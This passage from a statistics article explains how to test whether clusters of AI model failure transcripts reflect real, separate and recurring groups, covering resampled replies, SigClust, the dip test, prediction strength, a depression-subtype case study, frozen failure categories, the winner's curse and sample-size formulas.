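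The remedy is hard to apply because the distribution of the second part given the first depends on both the unknown means and the unknown covariance, and standard software cannot separate the two. In the immune-cell comparison, a version of fission for counts did slightly better than thinning on cells of a single type, but its p-values were still slightly too small. On cells of two types, it flagged 644 genes, fewer than any other method.

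### Predicting one part from the other

Dharamshi, Zou and Witten (2026), in *Testing hypotheses via orthogonalization*, propose a way to handle dependent parts that works for many more distributions. The evaluator draws noise w from a symmetric distribution of their choice and forms

x₁ = x + w and x₂ = x − w.

The clustering uses x₁. The test then predicts x₂ from x₁ on the assumption that the two clusters follow the same distribution. Since x₂ = 2x − x₁, the prediction is

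expected x₂ = 2 × (expected x given x₁) − x₁.

If the assumption is true, the errors of this prediction are uncorrelated with anything computed from x₁, including the cluster labels. If the clusters really differ, the prediction is wrong, and its errors are usually correlated with some function of x₁. The test multiplies each error by a chosen function of x₁, averages the products, and checks whether the average is further from zero than chance would explain.

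The 100 replies show how orthogonalization differs from thinning. If their lengths and the added noise both have variance 1, the expected x₂ is zero whatever x₁ is, as in correct thinning. If the noise has variance 3 instead, the expected length given x₁ is x₁/4, so the expected x₂ is −x₁/2. A test based on thinning would wrongly treat this reversed pattern as a difference between the clusters, whereas orthogonalization calculates the pattern and subtracts it.

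The evaluator must fit the prediction model as though the two clusters had the same distribution. A flexible regression of x₂ on x₁ would also fit real differences between the clusters, and the test would have no power. Adding too little noise also removes the test's power.

Dharamshi, Zou and Witten tried the method on counts with more zeros than a Poisson distribution would produce. They generated data with 2, 10 or 50 features and between 100 and 500 observations per feature, used k-means to form three clusters from x₁, and tested whether the two largest had the same distribution. When there were no real groups, the test controlled its error rate in every setting, over 500 data sets each. For each of 500 data sets with two features, they also fixed x₁ and redrew x₂ 500 times. The test's guarantee holds only approximately, in large samples, and the error rate given x₁ came closer to the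 target as the sample grew. Power rose with the sample size and the distance between the groups, and was higher when the chosen function used the overall size of x₁ as well as the cluster label.

Counts with many zeros resemble the word counts of short failure descriptions, so the method may suit these descriptions better than tests that assume normal data. But the simulated features were independent, whereas words tend to occur together. When applied to clusters, the method also needs the right family of distributions, because a poor model can make the predictions wrong even for a single group. At 100 observations per feature, the 700 descriptions of Sun and colleagues would allow only seven features, far fewer than the number of words in their vocabulary.

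### Sampling a second reply to every prompt

Sequencing destroys a cell, so a biologist cannot measure the same cell twice. An evaluator can send the same prompt to a model again, and this gives a much simpler way to split the data:

1. Sample one reply to each prompt, and cluster the replies by any method.
2. Give each prompt the cluster label of its first reply.
3. Sample a second reply to every prompt, with the same model and settings.
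4. Compare the second replies between the labels with an ordinary test.

To see why this works, write the features of the two replies to prompt i as

yᵢ = μᵢ + eᵢ and y′ᵢ = μᵢ + e′ᵢ,

where μᵢ is the average over all the replies that the model could give to that prompt, and eᵢ and e′ᵢ are independent sampling noise. The labels depend only on the first replies and are therefore independent of the noise in the second replies. For the second replies, A and B are just two groups of prompts fixed in advance. The null hypothesis is the one behind claim 1, that the average μᵢ is the same in both. The argument is the one that Neufeld and colleagues give for any two independent parts, and it allows even unrecorded exploration of the first.

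The evaluator does not need to know the covariance or add noise. The features need not be normally distributed, as long as the clusters are large enough for a t-test on averages. Rewordings of one prompt do not invalidate the test, because what they share is part of μᵢ and only the sampling noise has to be independent. The impossibility result does not apply, since each prompt now has two observations with the same mean and covariance.

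In the earlier example of 100 replies to one request, the gap shrank from 1.60 to about 0.2 when new replies were given the labels of the old ones. A t-test on the new replies would reject the null hypothesis about 5% of the time.

If the 100 replies answer different requests, the gap between the second replies directly measures the part of the difference that persists. Suppose that half of the variance in length comes from the requests and half from sampling, and that both follow normal distributions. The first gap is again 1.60, and the second is about half of that, 0.80. The t-statistic for the second replies would typically be above 4. Rejecting the null hypothesis is correct here, but claim 2, that the clusters are separate, still needs other evidence.

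The evaluator has to choose the features, the principal components and the pairs of clusters to compare before looking at the second replies, and still has to apply a Bonferroni correction for the number of pairs. The evaluator should also sample with the settings that matter in practice. At temperature zero, where the model always picks its most likely next word, the second reply nearly repeats the first, so the test gives almost the same result as the naive test.

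Agent runs need more care, because everything random has to start afresh in each run. If the first run deleted a file or left notes in the agent's memory, the second run starts under different conditions. If a tool was broken during both runs, the outage will look like a persistent difference between prompts. In a multi-turn conversation, a program that plays the tester can repeat the whole attempt from the same starting instructions, and the label then applies to those instructions. With a human tester, the evaluator can keep the conversation up to the last reply and resample only that reply, but this tests less of the randomness.

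Pipelines that cluster only failures have another problem, because the second reply may be a success and leave no failure to describe. The evaluator can keep sampling each prompt until the model fails again. If the model fails on a prompt 5% of the time, this takes 20 further replies on average. The comparison then covers only how the model fails on these prompts and does not measure how often.

Second replies can also be used to estimate the noise covariance that the other methods need. μᵢ cancels in the difference between two replies to the same prompt, so the covariance of that difference is twice that of the sampling noise, however the prompts are grouped. An estimate from these differences avoids the circularity that Hivert and colleagues describe. It also excludes the distance between groups, which an overall estimate from separate transcripts would include. An evaluator who cannot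 rerun everything could sample two extra replies for a few hundred prompts, estimate the covariance of 20 components from the differences, and use it in a selective test or in thinning. This assumes that the noise is similar for all prompts, which may be wrong if some prompts always produce the same short refusal and others produce long, varied answers.

The method can only detect differences between prompts. In the earlier example of a model that complies with one request 30% of the time, the first replies may split into refusals and compliant answers. But all the replies come from the same prompt, so about 30% of the second replies will be compliant whichever label the first reply received, and the test will find no difference. For the same reason, the test will not detect two distinct ways of failing on the same prompt.

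The result also holds only for the prompts in the data. If most of the prompts are questions about being invisible, like those from Perez and colleagues' automated attacker, the second replies will answer the same questions. If a difference persists in those replies, the model's sampling noise did not create it. To show that the difference extends to other questions, the evaluator needs new prompts and a rule that assigns them to clusters without using the replies under test.

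## Checking whether the groups are separate and reappear

Resampled replies, selective tests and data thinning can show that two clusters differ on average, but not that they are separate, because any cut through a continuum also gives groups whose averages truly differ. To test for separation, an evaluator has to compare the clustering with clusterings of data that has no groups. Many evaluators instead cite getting the same clusters when they repeat the analysis, which doesn't establish separation because a cut through a continuum can also reappear.

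### Prompts along a line

Suppose 100 prompts ask for the same dangerous information, in even steps from a vague question (0) to a demand for exact instructions (1). One feature of the replies, such as how technical they are, equals the prompt's position on this scale plus sampling noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. K-means with two clusters splits the replies near 0.5. The evaluator then samples a second reply to every prompt, groups these replies by the cluster of the first reply, and compares the two groups' means. The means typically differ by about 0.48, with a t-statistic of about 13.

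Rejecting the null hypothesis is correct here, because the prompts below 0.5 have a true average of 0.25 and those above it have a true average of 0.75. But a cut at 0.3 would give true averages of 0.15 and 0.65, and the gap would still be 0.5, as it would be for a cut anywhere else on the line. So we can't use the size of the gap to tell where a boundary lies, or whether there is one.

The failure rates can mislead in the same way. If the model's failure rate rises steadily from 10% at one end of the scale to 50% at the other, the model fails on 20% of prompts in one half and 40% in the other, and new prompts would reproduce the difference. Yet it fails about 30% of the time on prompts at both 0.49 and 0.51, so a developer looking for a fault that begins at 0.5 will not find one.

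### Comparing with data that have no groups

Tests for separation share a basic procedure:

1. Summarize how clustered the real data look in one number.
2. Generate many data sets that resemble the real one but contain no groups.
3. Run the same clustering procedure on each of them, including any step that selects features or the number of clusters.
4. Take as the p-value the proportion of these data sets that look at least as clustered as the real one.

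Reclustering in each repetition makes the comparison fair. Shuffling the clustered features while keeping the labels fixed fails because it skips this step. Unlike a selective test, the reclustering procedure uses every repetition, whichever clusters the algorithm returns.

SigClust, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2008, uses the 2-means cluster index as its summary:

index = (sum of squared distances to the transcripts' own cluster centres) / (sum of squared distances to the overall centre).

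A lower index means tighter clusters. With one feature, it is about 0.36 when k-means splits a single normal group.

The null hypothesis is that all the data come from one normal distribution, with any covariance. Rotating or shifting a cloud of points does not change the index, so SigClust needs only the variance along each of the cloud's main axes. These variances are still hard to estimate when the embeddings are long and there are only a few hundred transcripts. SigClust therefore assumes that most of the variance lies along a few axes and that the rest contain only background noise. *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding* (2013) develops one way to estimate the variances.

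A SigClust rejection means that the data do not follow a single normal distribution. The prompts on the line do not follow one, even though they form no groups. Their replies have an index of about 0.28, which is low enough for SigClust to reject in most cases.

*Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (Kimes, Liu and colleagues, 2014) extends the test to every merge in a tree. For each merge, they fit a normal distribution to the observations below it, simulate data sets of the same size, and cluster them with the same hierarchical algorithm. In their example, one merge joined groups of 43 and 53 observations. None of the 1,000 simulated data sets had an index as low as the observed one, and in 2% the clusters merged at a distance at least as great.

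They start at the top of the tree and test a merge only if the test rejected at the merge directly above it. Without this rule, the procedure would go on to test halves of a single normal group. Half of a normal distribution is not itself normal, so those tests would tend to reject and break one group into many. The cutoff also becomes stricter further down the tree:

cutoff = 0.05 × (observations below the merge − 1) / (all observations − 1).

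In a tree of Sun and colleagues' 700 descriptions, a merge that covered 43 of them would need a p-value below 0.003.

In six simulated settings with 1,000 features and no groups, each with 100 data sets, this test never rejected at the top of the tree. Its power depends heavily on the distance between groups. With two features and three groups of 50 arranged in a line, the version based on the index found exactly three clusters in 29 of 100 data sets when neighbouring centres were 3 standard deviations apart, and in 87 when they were 4 apart. On 300 tumours of three cancer types, the test was significant at the two splits that separated the types and at no others. It is less suited to transcripts, because a homogeneous set of failure descriptions with mostly zero word counts is far from normally distributed, and the test may reject for that reason alone.

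An evaluator can avoid assuming normality by shuffling each feature separately among the transcripts, so that one transcript's length ends up with another's number of apologies, and then reclustering. This keeps the distribution of every feature but removes the correlations between them, so the null hypothesis is that the features are independent. For example, suppose length and apologies follow one joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8. The data form a long, narrow cloud, which k-means cuts across the middle with an index of about 0.43. Shuffling makes the cloud round and raises the index to about 0.68. The test will reject the null hypothesis because longer transcripts contain more apologies, even though there is only one group. With a single feature, shuffling only reorders the same values, so the index never changes.

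In *ClusterDE*, Lee, Song and colleagues describe software that takes two clusters of cells and generates the same number of synthetic cells from a single population. Each gene keeps its mean and variance, and the genes keep roughly the same rank correlations (how consistently two genes rise and fall together). By default, the counts follow a negative binomial distribution, which allows more variation than a Poisson distribution. The user runs the whole pipeline on the synthetic cells, adjusting the clustering until it returns exactly two clusters, and then tests every gene in both the real and synthetic data.

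Each gene's contrast score is the negative logarithm of its p-value in the real data minus that of its p-value in the synthetic data. With base-10 logarithms, a gene with p-values of 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, respectively, scores only 1. The software reports genes above a cutoff chosen to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported. In the worked example, both clusters consisted of the same type of immune cell, and the software reported no genes.

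For transcripts, words or other countable features could take the place of genes. The test reports a feature if it differs between the clusters by more than splitting a single synthetic population would explain. Bi and colleagues point out that this works only if the synthetic data reproduce whatever creates false separation in the real data. For example, if the number of times testers repeat a request is spread evenly from 1 to 40, no negative binomial distribution will match it, and the number of repetitions may still appear to separate two groups.

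### Looking for more than one peak

Hivert and colleagues suggest the dip test, which is designed for continua. If two clusters are separate on some feature, the feature's distribution should have two peaks with a valley between them. The test checks for this valley using the cumulative curve, which gives the share of transcripts at or below each value. If the distribution has one peak, the curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it, whereas a second peak makes it steepen again. The dip is the largest vertical distance between the data's curve and the closest cumulative curve of a distribution with only one peak.

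The null hypothesis is that the feature's distribution has one peak, of any shape. The test computes a p-value by comparing the observed dip with the dips in samples from a uniform distribution, which in large samples has the largest dip of any single-peaked distribution. The prompts on the line are therefore the hardest case for the test, and it should reject the null hypothesis for them at most about 5% of the time. The evaluator must include any clusters that lie between the two being compared, because leaving them out would create a valley.

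The test needs a clear valley between peaks to detect more than one. On 333 penguins of three species, it found more than one peak in only two of twelve comparisons, while ordinary t-tests found differences in eleven. The species differ, but most of their measurements overlap.

Groups can also be far apart without a valley in any single feature. Hivert and colleagues note that a difference of one standard deviation on each of 50 features is enough to separate two groups. If the features are independent, the centres are √50, or about 7, standard deviations apart, yet each feature still has only one peak. Text embeddings probably spread differences over many features too. Instead of testing single features, an evaluator can test the transcripts' positions along the line that joins the two centres. That line should be computed from replies to other prompts, because when there are more features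 than transcripts, some line will separate almost any two sets of transcripts perfectly.

### How the choice of null decides the answer

The table shows what three tests would conclude about one feature, given a large sample. All the values are calculated for ideal distributions.

| Distribution of the feature | 2-means index | Index compared with a normal group | Index compared with an even spread | Dip test |
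|---|---|---|---|---|
| one normal group | 0.36 | no rejection | no rejection | no rejection |
| even spread | 0.25 | rejects | no rejection | no rejection |
| two equal normal groups, 2 standard deviations apart | 0.32 | rejects | no rejection | no rejection |
| two equal normal groups, 3 apart | 0.25 | rejects | no rejection | rejects |
| two equal normal groups, 4 apart | 0.19 | rejects | rejects | rejects |

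The tests give different results on the middle three rows, although each result is correct for that test's own null hypothesis. Two equal normal groups produce two peaks only when their centres are more than 2 standard deviations apart. At exactly 2, the dip test will not detect the groups, however much data there is. SigClust will detect them, but it will also reject its null hypothesis when the data are spread evenly.

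To support claim 2, that the clusters are separate, an evaluator should therefore use a null hypothesis that includes the continuum a sceptic would propose. Rejecting only a normal distribution is much weaker evidence. The dip test uses a suitable null hypothesis for one feature. For a whole pipeline, the evaluator can simulate transcript features that vary along the suspected continuum, such as the number of repetitions, and run the clustering again on the simulated data.

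Failing to reject the hypothesis of a single group never establishes that there is only one. *What are the true clusters?* (Hennig, 2015) cites a result by Donoho that for any distribution, there are others with more peaks that no amount of data could distinguish from it. Data can therefore show that a feature has at least two peaks, but not that it has only one.

### Whether the same clusters come back

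The usual way to check claim 4, recurrence, is to cluster two parts of the data separately and measure how well the results agree. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) clusters a random 70% of the observations and trains a classifier to recognize the clusters. It then compares the classifier's predictions for the other 30% with the clusters that the clustering algorithm finds there. An alternative is to recluster many random subsets and record how often each pair of observations ends up in the same cluster. Assignments are uncertain for pairs that are together in about half of the subsets.

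Tibshirani and Walther (2005), in *Cluster Validation by Prediction Strength*, turn the agreement into a score. They cluster a training half and a test half separately, then assign each test observation to the nearest training centre. For each test cluster, they calculate

share kept together = (pairs in the test cluster that the training centres also put together) / (all pairs in the test cluster).

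The prediction strength is the lowest of these shares, averaged over several random splits of the data. They recommend the largest number of clusters whose prediction strength is above 0.8 or 0.9. In gene data from 85 breast-cancer patients, the division between the two main branches of the tree had a prediction strength of only 0.59.

Using the lowest share instead of the average matters when there are many clusters. Suppose failures form 15 stable groups and the evaluator asks for 16 clusters. One group then splits in two at an unstable place, while the other 14 come back unchanged. As Tibshirani and Walther explain, average agreement would still be about 14/15, or 93%, which would hide the unstable split that the lowest share would reveal.

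Kapp and Tibshirani proposed the in-group proportion in 2007. It assigns each new observation to the old cluster with the nearest centre, so the new data don't need to be reclustered. Each cluster's score is the share of its new members whose nearest neighbour in the new data is also in that cluster.

None of these scores shows that the clusters are separate. Suppose an evaluator has 200 prompts spread evenly along the line and splits them at random into two halves. K-means cuts each half near 0.5, and the two cuts typically differ by about 0.03. The prediction strength is then about 0.88, and it rises to about 0.96 with 2,000 prompts. The in-group proportion is about 0.99 for 100 new prompts, because only the two prompts beside the cut could have a nearest neighbour on the other side. Even a single normally distributed group reaches a prediction strength of about 0.91 with 2,000 transcripts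 and one feature.

A clustering is stable when one way of dividing the data is better than all the others. For example, k-means will always cut a long, narrow cloud of points across the middle, so the result is stable. In a round cloud, cuts in all directions are equally good, so the result changes from sample to sample. High stability may therefore mean only that the transcripts vary more along one direction than along the others. Low stability is more informative, because an evaluator can hardly claim that a cluster recurs if it disappears from half of the data.

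Rewordings of a prompt also make clusters look more stable than they are. If ten versions of one prompt are split between the two halves, a cluster of that prompt's transcripts will reappear in both. The evaluator should keep each family of rewordings in the same half and repeat the entire pipeline in each half, not only its last step.

*Validation of cluster analysis results on validation data* (Ullmann, Hennig and Boulesteix, 2022) organizes such checks into a framework for data not used in the original clustering. The framework covers internal validation (whether clusters in the new data are compact and separate), external validation (whether they match information not used in the clustering), stability, and visual inspection. For transcripts, external information could be the verdicts of people who had not seen the clusters. Clusters that pass one kind of check may still fail another.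 A study of depression shows how easily readers can mistake external validation for evidence of separate groups.

### The four biotypes of depression

Drysdale, Grosenick and colleagues (2016), in *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression*, aimed to divide depression into subtypes by brain activity. They scanned people at rest and measured how strongly activity in each pair of 258 brain regions rose and fell together, which gave about 33,000 measures per person. They clustered 220 patients to form the subtypes.

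Drysdale and colleagues first kept fewer than 200 of the brain measures, those that correlated most strongly with the patients' symptoms. They then used canonical correlation analysis to find weighted combinations of these measures that correlated as strongly as possible with weighted combinations of 17 symptoms. One combination was related to loss of pleasure and another to anxiety, so each patient had two scores. Hierarchical clustering of these scores gave four clusters, which they called biotypes, each with 20% to 34% of the patients. They chose four because this number maximized the ratio of variance between clusters to variance within them, while keeping each cluster large enough to study.

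Drysdale and colleagues had seemingly strong evidence for their biotypes, but they did not compare their clusters with clusters found in data with no groups. Classifiers diagnosed the biotypes from brain scans with sensitivity and specificity of 82% to 93%, including in a separate sample of 477 people. The biotypes also had different symptom profiles and predicted which of 154 patients responded to magnetic stimulation of the brain.

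In *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* (2019), Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues applied the procedure to 187 other patients with depression, anxiety or both, and added the missing tests. They selected 150 of 37,675 brain measures and found correlations of 0.99 and 0.97 between the brain and symptom scores. An ordinary test that ignored the selection gave p-values below 0.0001. They then shuffled the symptoms among the patients 1,999 times and repeated the selection each time. Correlations this high were common in the shuffled data, with p-values of 0.64 and 0.99. In patients held out of the analysis, the correlations averaged 0.07 and −0.07.

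To test the clusters, they simulated sets of 187 patients from a single normal distribution with the same covariance as the real scores. They reclustered each set and recorded the best value of each clustering index across the numbers of clusters tried. In the real data, three clusters scored best, with a silhouette score of 0.34 and a variance ratio of 109. The p-values were 0.19 and 0.45, so simulated data without groups often scored at least as high.

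They also reran the whole analysis leaving out one patient at a time, and patients' scores and cluster assignments changed markedly. Drysdale and colleagues had reported stable clusters, but they resampled patients only after fixing the brain measures and their combinations, so their check could not detect instability in those earlier steps.

This does not refute the original biotypes. Dinga and colleagues studied patients who were less ill on average, some of whom had only anxiety, and used a different symptom questionnaire. With 187 patients, their tests may also have missed real groups. Their stronger argument is that the original evidence can be explained without groups. They accept that the original study gave indirect evidence of a real link between brain activity and symptoms, since 92 patients left out of the clustering showed similar symptom profiles once assigned to the biotypes.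 But this link can be continuous. The chance of responding to treatment may also change smoothly with the two scores, and if so, dividing patients into four types loses information. In their hypothetical example, a small change in a patient's scores moves the patient across a boundary and lowers the predicted chance of response from 80% to 20%.

Later work has not settled the number of subtypes. *Dimensional Neuroimaging Endophenotypes* reviews studies that used the same kind of brain scan and found two, three or four subtypes, with conflicting links to symptoms. *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety* reports six, using scores based on a theory of brain circuits instead of a data-driven selection.

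A transcript pipeline can easily follow these steps. An evaluator might keep the embedding components that correlate best with the verdicts, cluster the transcripts on them, and choose the number of clusters with the best silhouette score. To check the result as Dinga and colleagues did, the evaluator would shuffle the verdicts and select the components again, then simulate data with no groups, cluster it, and choose the number of clusters in the same way.

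### Which clusters count as true

Even a perfect test for separation would not show which clusters are the right ones. Hennig argues that what counts as a true cluster depends on what the researcher wants the clusters for. He distinguishes realist aims, which concern structure that exists regardless of the researcher, from constructive aims, which involve dividing the data for a practical purpose. Researchers with realist aims "should not hope that the data alone reveals real structure", because they must first decide what kind of structure would count and how it would appear in the data.

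The properties people want from clusters can also conflict. Hennig lists thirteen, including small distances within clusters, gaps between them, stability, and a good match to external information. For example, a dense, connected region may be well separated from everything else but still contain points that are far apart. K-means would cut such a region into compact pieces, while a density-based algorithm would keep it whole. For failure clusters, compactness matters if a developer will read three typical transcripts and assume they represent the rest, while separation matters if the developer expects each cluster to have its own cause.

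A real distinction may also leave no gap in the data. In Hennig's example, men and women may answer an attitude survey in much the same way. A model may give wrong answers because it lacks a fact or misread the question, and the transcripts may look alike. An embedding would then show one cluster for two faults that need different fixes. Anyone who claims that clusters correspond to causes has to explain why those causes would affect the text and give evidence beyond the embedding, such as a fix that removes one kind of failure and leaves the other.

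If the aim is constructive, the groups can be cut from a continuum. A developer can divide the prompts on the line between two teams at 0.5, as long as the report states the cutoff and does not describe the halves as two separate faults. For predicting failures, a prompt's position on the line is more useful than its label, because it gives a failure rate of about 30% for both prompts next to the cut.

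## Testing a fixed failure category on new transcripts

To test a failure cluster on new transcripts, an evaluator first has to turn it into a failure category by writing a rule for deciding which transcripts belong. If the evaluator fixes that rule before collecting the new transcripts, an ordinary test of failure rates is valid without correction for the clustering. This works even if the cluster was only part of a continuum, because the evaluator is now testing whether the model fails more often on one side of a stated boundary.

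In the earlier example of 400 attack prompts, the model failed on 35% of the prompts in the worst cluster and on 13% of the others. Suppose most prompts in the worst cluster ask for dangerous information as part of a story. The evaluator can test this pattern as follows:

1. Write a definition of the category that uses only the prompt, such as "asks for the information inside a fictional story".
2. Freeze the definition, the rule for verdicts, the model version and its settings, the number of transcripts, and the analysis.
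3. Collect new prompts inside and outside the category, and send them to the model in mixed order.
4. Obtain a verdict on each reply from a person or judge model that does not know the category or the hypothesis.
5. Compare the failure rates inside and outside the category.
6. Report both rates and an interval for the difference, whatever the result.

Because the definition uses only the prompt, the evaluator can sort a large pool of prompts before running the model, then run it only on the ones the test requires. This helps when the category is rare. If 4% of prompts belong to it, the evaluator has to sort about 7,500 prompts to find 300, but runs the model only on those 300 and the comparison group.

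### Writing the rule and freezing it

Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022), in *How to make causal inferences using texts*, call such a rule a codebook function. They write for social scientists, who often discover topics in a set of texts and then measure how an experiment affects those topics. The rule can assign each new prompt to the nearest old cluster centre, as long as the evaluator then compares verdicts and not the features used to assign the prompts.

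A good rule matches its name, so that a reader who goes from the label to the text is surprised as little as possible (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018, in the preprint of the same paper). They note that researchers are tempted to choose a label more general than the rule. For example, "fails on fiction" is a more interesting claim than "fails on short stories that contain a recipe", but it also covers poems and film scripts, which the cluster may never have included.

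The evaluator can revise the definition as often as necessary while looking only at old transcripts, but any revision made after seeing the new ones requires another new set. In an experiment described in the preprint, Egami and colleagues asked people how the government should treat a man who had entered the United States illegally, and told some of them that he had previously committed a violent crime. They found and labelled topics in half of the answers, but when they applied the topics to the other half, some labels turned out to be wrong. Relabelling at that point would have defeated the purpose of the split, so they ran the experiment again with 1,000 new respondents. This time two team members labelled the topics independently and agreed on the labels before looking at the test half.

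Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025), in *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, recommend that a third party hold back the test data until the researcher has committed to a final list of categories and archived that list, rather than the procedure that produced it. They argue that when language models do part of the work, registering the whole analysis, including the clustering, before collecting any data is too strict, because it prevents the researcher from discarding useless categories. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone can repeat the analysis, because the same model can give different output on a second run.

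### Why an ordinary test is valid

Egami and colleagues use an example to show why discovery and testing need separate texts. Four people answer a question, and two of them receive a treatment first. Two of the four would write about candidates' morals if treated and about taxes otherwise, while the other two would write about polarization if treated and about immigration otherwise. The researcher finds either two topics or four, depending on which two people receive the treatment. Because the categories change between repetitions of the experiment, there is no fixed quantity to estimate. A rule fixed on earlier texts gives the same categories in every repetition.

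For failure categories, the null hypothesis is

P(failure | prompt inside the category) = P(failure | prompt outside it).

The categories depend only on the prompts and on a rule that existed before the new replies, so chance variation in those replies can't affect them. The two groups are therefore as fixed as the English and Welsh requests in the first significance test example.

The comparison becomes meaningless if the category depends on the reply. If the definition is "the model invents a citation", the category's failure rate is necessarily 100%. Sun and colleagues' sixteen clusters have this problem because they group descriptions of what went wrong. An evaluator can still test such a category by measuring the share of new transcripts that meet the definition and comparing it between groups that don't depend on the replies, such as two models or two languages.

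Even with a prompt-based category, a higher failure rate does not show that the feature in the definition causes the failures. Prompts that contain stories may also be longer, and the length may cause the failures. Egami and colleagues explain that a causal reading requires assuming either that the text's other features are unrelated to the one in the definition or that they do not affect the outcome. The evaluator needs neither assumption to claim only that failures are more frequent in the category. To test whether the story causes failures, the evaluator can write every request with and without it and compare the failure rates.

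### Categories that a language model proposes

Evaluators now often ask a language model to propose the categories, and two studies have tested such proposals on new texts. Modarressi and colleagues took 200 abstracts of econometrics papers, which one team member had sorted by whether they matched that person's research interests. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro read half of the abstracts with their group labels and proposed five themes on which the groups differed. A different team member then scored the other half on each theme from 0 to 3. Emphasis on causal effects averaged 1.45 in one group and 0.24 in the other, so the groups clearly differed on that theme. The theme of networks and auctions averaged 0.34 and 0.38, which is essentially no difference.

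Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, automated both steps. They compared a model before and after a change, such as further training. One language model read about 20 pairs of replies and described how the two versions differed. Another used this description to score how well replies to new prompts fitted one version or the other, without being told which version had written each reply. They measured success by the AUC, which here is the chance that a random reply from the changed version is scored as fitting that version better than a random reply from the original does. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

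An average of 108 of 135 descriptions passed at a false discovery rate of 5% after training on reasoning examples, which changed the model a great deal. In another model, whose developers had tried to erase its knowledge of Harry Potter, none of the 135 descriptions passed on prompts about personality and values. This suggests that the test can reject plausible descriptions when there is little to find. On a set of sentence-completion prompts, 10 of 50 passed, but their average AUC was only 0.59, so the differences may be real but are small.

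A description can pass the test and still be incorrect, as a control experiment shows. Pope and colleagues gave one copy of a model a hidden instruction to adopt a certain personality, then checked whether the procedure could identify it. On average, 34.6 of 35 descriptions passed, but only about 65% of those described the hidden personality. The rest typically described related, less specific traits, yet still distinguished the two copies with an average AUC of 0.90. Similarly, "asks for the information inside a story" could pass on new prompts because it picks out the right prompts for the wrong reason.

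### The winner's curse

Evaluators usually replicate the category with the highest failure rate, and that rate is likely to be an overestimate. Suppose there are 25 categories with 30 transcripts each, and the true failure rate is 20% in all of them. The chance that one category has exactly k failures follows the binomial formula,

P(k failures) = (number of ways to choose k of 30) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8³⁰⁻ᵏ.

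A failure rate of 40% or more means at least 12 failures. Adding up the formula from k = 12 to k = 30 gives a probability of 0.0095 for any one category. The chance that all 25 categories stay below 40% is (1 − 0.0095)²⁵, so the chance that at least one reaches it is

1 − (1 − 0.0095)²⁵ ≈ 0.21.

About one evaluation in five would therefore report a category with twice the normal failure rate, even though all the categories have the same true rate. On average, the worst of the 25 would show a rate of about 35%. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse. New transcripts remove it because the luck that put a category first does not carry over, so the category's expected rate is again 20%.

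*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) reports a pattern in real data that was probably due largely to chance. The researchers searched half of a set of benchmark questions for yes/no properties, such as whether a question is long, that were associated with Claude Haiku 4.5's error rate. They then checked the patterns on the other half. On a benchmark of questions about long documents, one property (many names and phrases in the text) went with an error rate 36 percentage points lower in the first half. The p-value was 0.008 before correction for the 34 properties tested and 0.28 after. In the second half, the gap was only 5 points.

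Real patterns can shrink too. Repantis and colleagues designed a test in which the model had to find a code by looking through linked tables. Its error rate was 67 points higher with three lookups than with one in the first half of the questions, and 48 points higher in the second half. A smaller gap on new transcripts therefore doesn't show that the category was false or that the model has improved.

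The winner's curse also leads evaluators to plan replications that are too small. If the evaluator with the 400 prompts assumes the true rates are 35% and 13%, 58 transcripts per group seem enough for 80% power. If the true rate in the category is only 25%, 80% power requires 167 per group, and a test with 58 will detect the difference only about 38% of the time. It is safer to plan for the smallest difference that would matter to the developer.

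### Testing several categories

An evaluator who tests all 25 categories on new transcripts faces the multiple-testing problem again. With a Bonferroni correction, each category needs a p-value below 0.05/25 = 0.002.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Pope and colleagues used, controls the false discovery rate instead. The evaluator sorts the 25 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.002, the next with 0.004, and so on up to 0.05. The evaluator then finds the last p-value in the list that falls below its limit and rejects the null hypothesis for that category and every category before it. This procedure has more power than Bonferroni when many categories really differ, but it allows some of the reported categories to be false positives. It suits a developer who will investigate each category further before acting.

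A better way to save power is to replicate fewer categories. The evaluator can pick the three most promising from the old transcripts and correct for only three tests, because the new transcripts played no part in the choice. Requiring a category to pass in both sets of data reduces false positives. Repantis and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the model's errors so that no real patterns remained. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, set to a false discovery rate of 10%, found at least one false pattern in about 5% to 7% of shuffles, but only about 1.5% of shuffles produced one that also passed the check on the second half of the data.

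New transcripts do not help if the evaluator selects again after seeing them. Bi and colleagues point out that a claim tested on an independent sample can still mislead if it was one of many candidates. If the evaluator retests 25 categories and highlights only the one with the largest gap, that gap is again subject to the winner's curse. The report should list all 25 results, with intervals that extend 3.09 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96 to match the Bonferroni threshold.

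### How many transcripts the test needs

For two groups of equal size with true failure rates p₁ and p₂, a standard formula for the number of transcripts in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold, since the observed gap must be at least that many standard errors from zero to be significant. The 0.84 comes from the target of 80% power, because the true gap must lie 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold for 80% of results to exceed it. The square roots measure the chance variation in the gap, first as the test calculates it under the null hypothesis and then as it really is when the rates differ.

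For rates of 30% and 20%, the formula gives

n = (1.200 + 0.512)² / 0.10² ≈ 293.

A Bonferroni correction for 25 categories raises the critical value from 1.96 to 3.09, which increases the first term to 1.892 and n to 578 per group. Without the correction, detecting a difference half as large, 25% against 20%, takes about 1,094 transcripts per group, almost four times as many as the larger difference requires.

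When the category is rare, the evaluator can partly make up for having few transcripts inside it by using more from outside it. With four times as many outside as inside, the evaluator needs about 180 inside and 710 outside. Even an unlimited number outside would only reduce the number needed inside to about 137.

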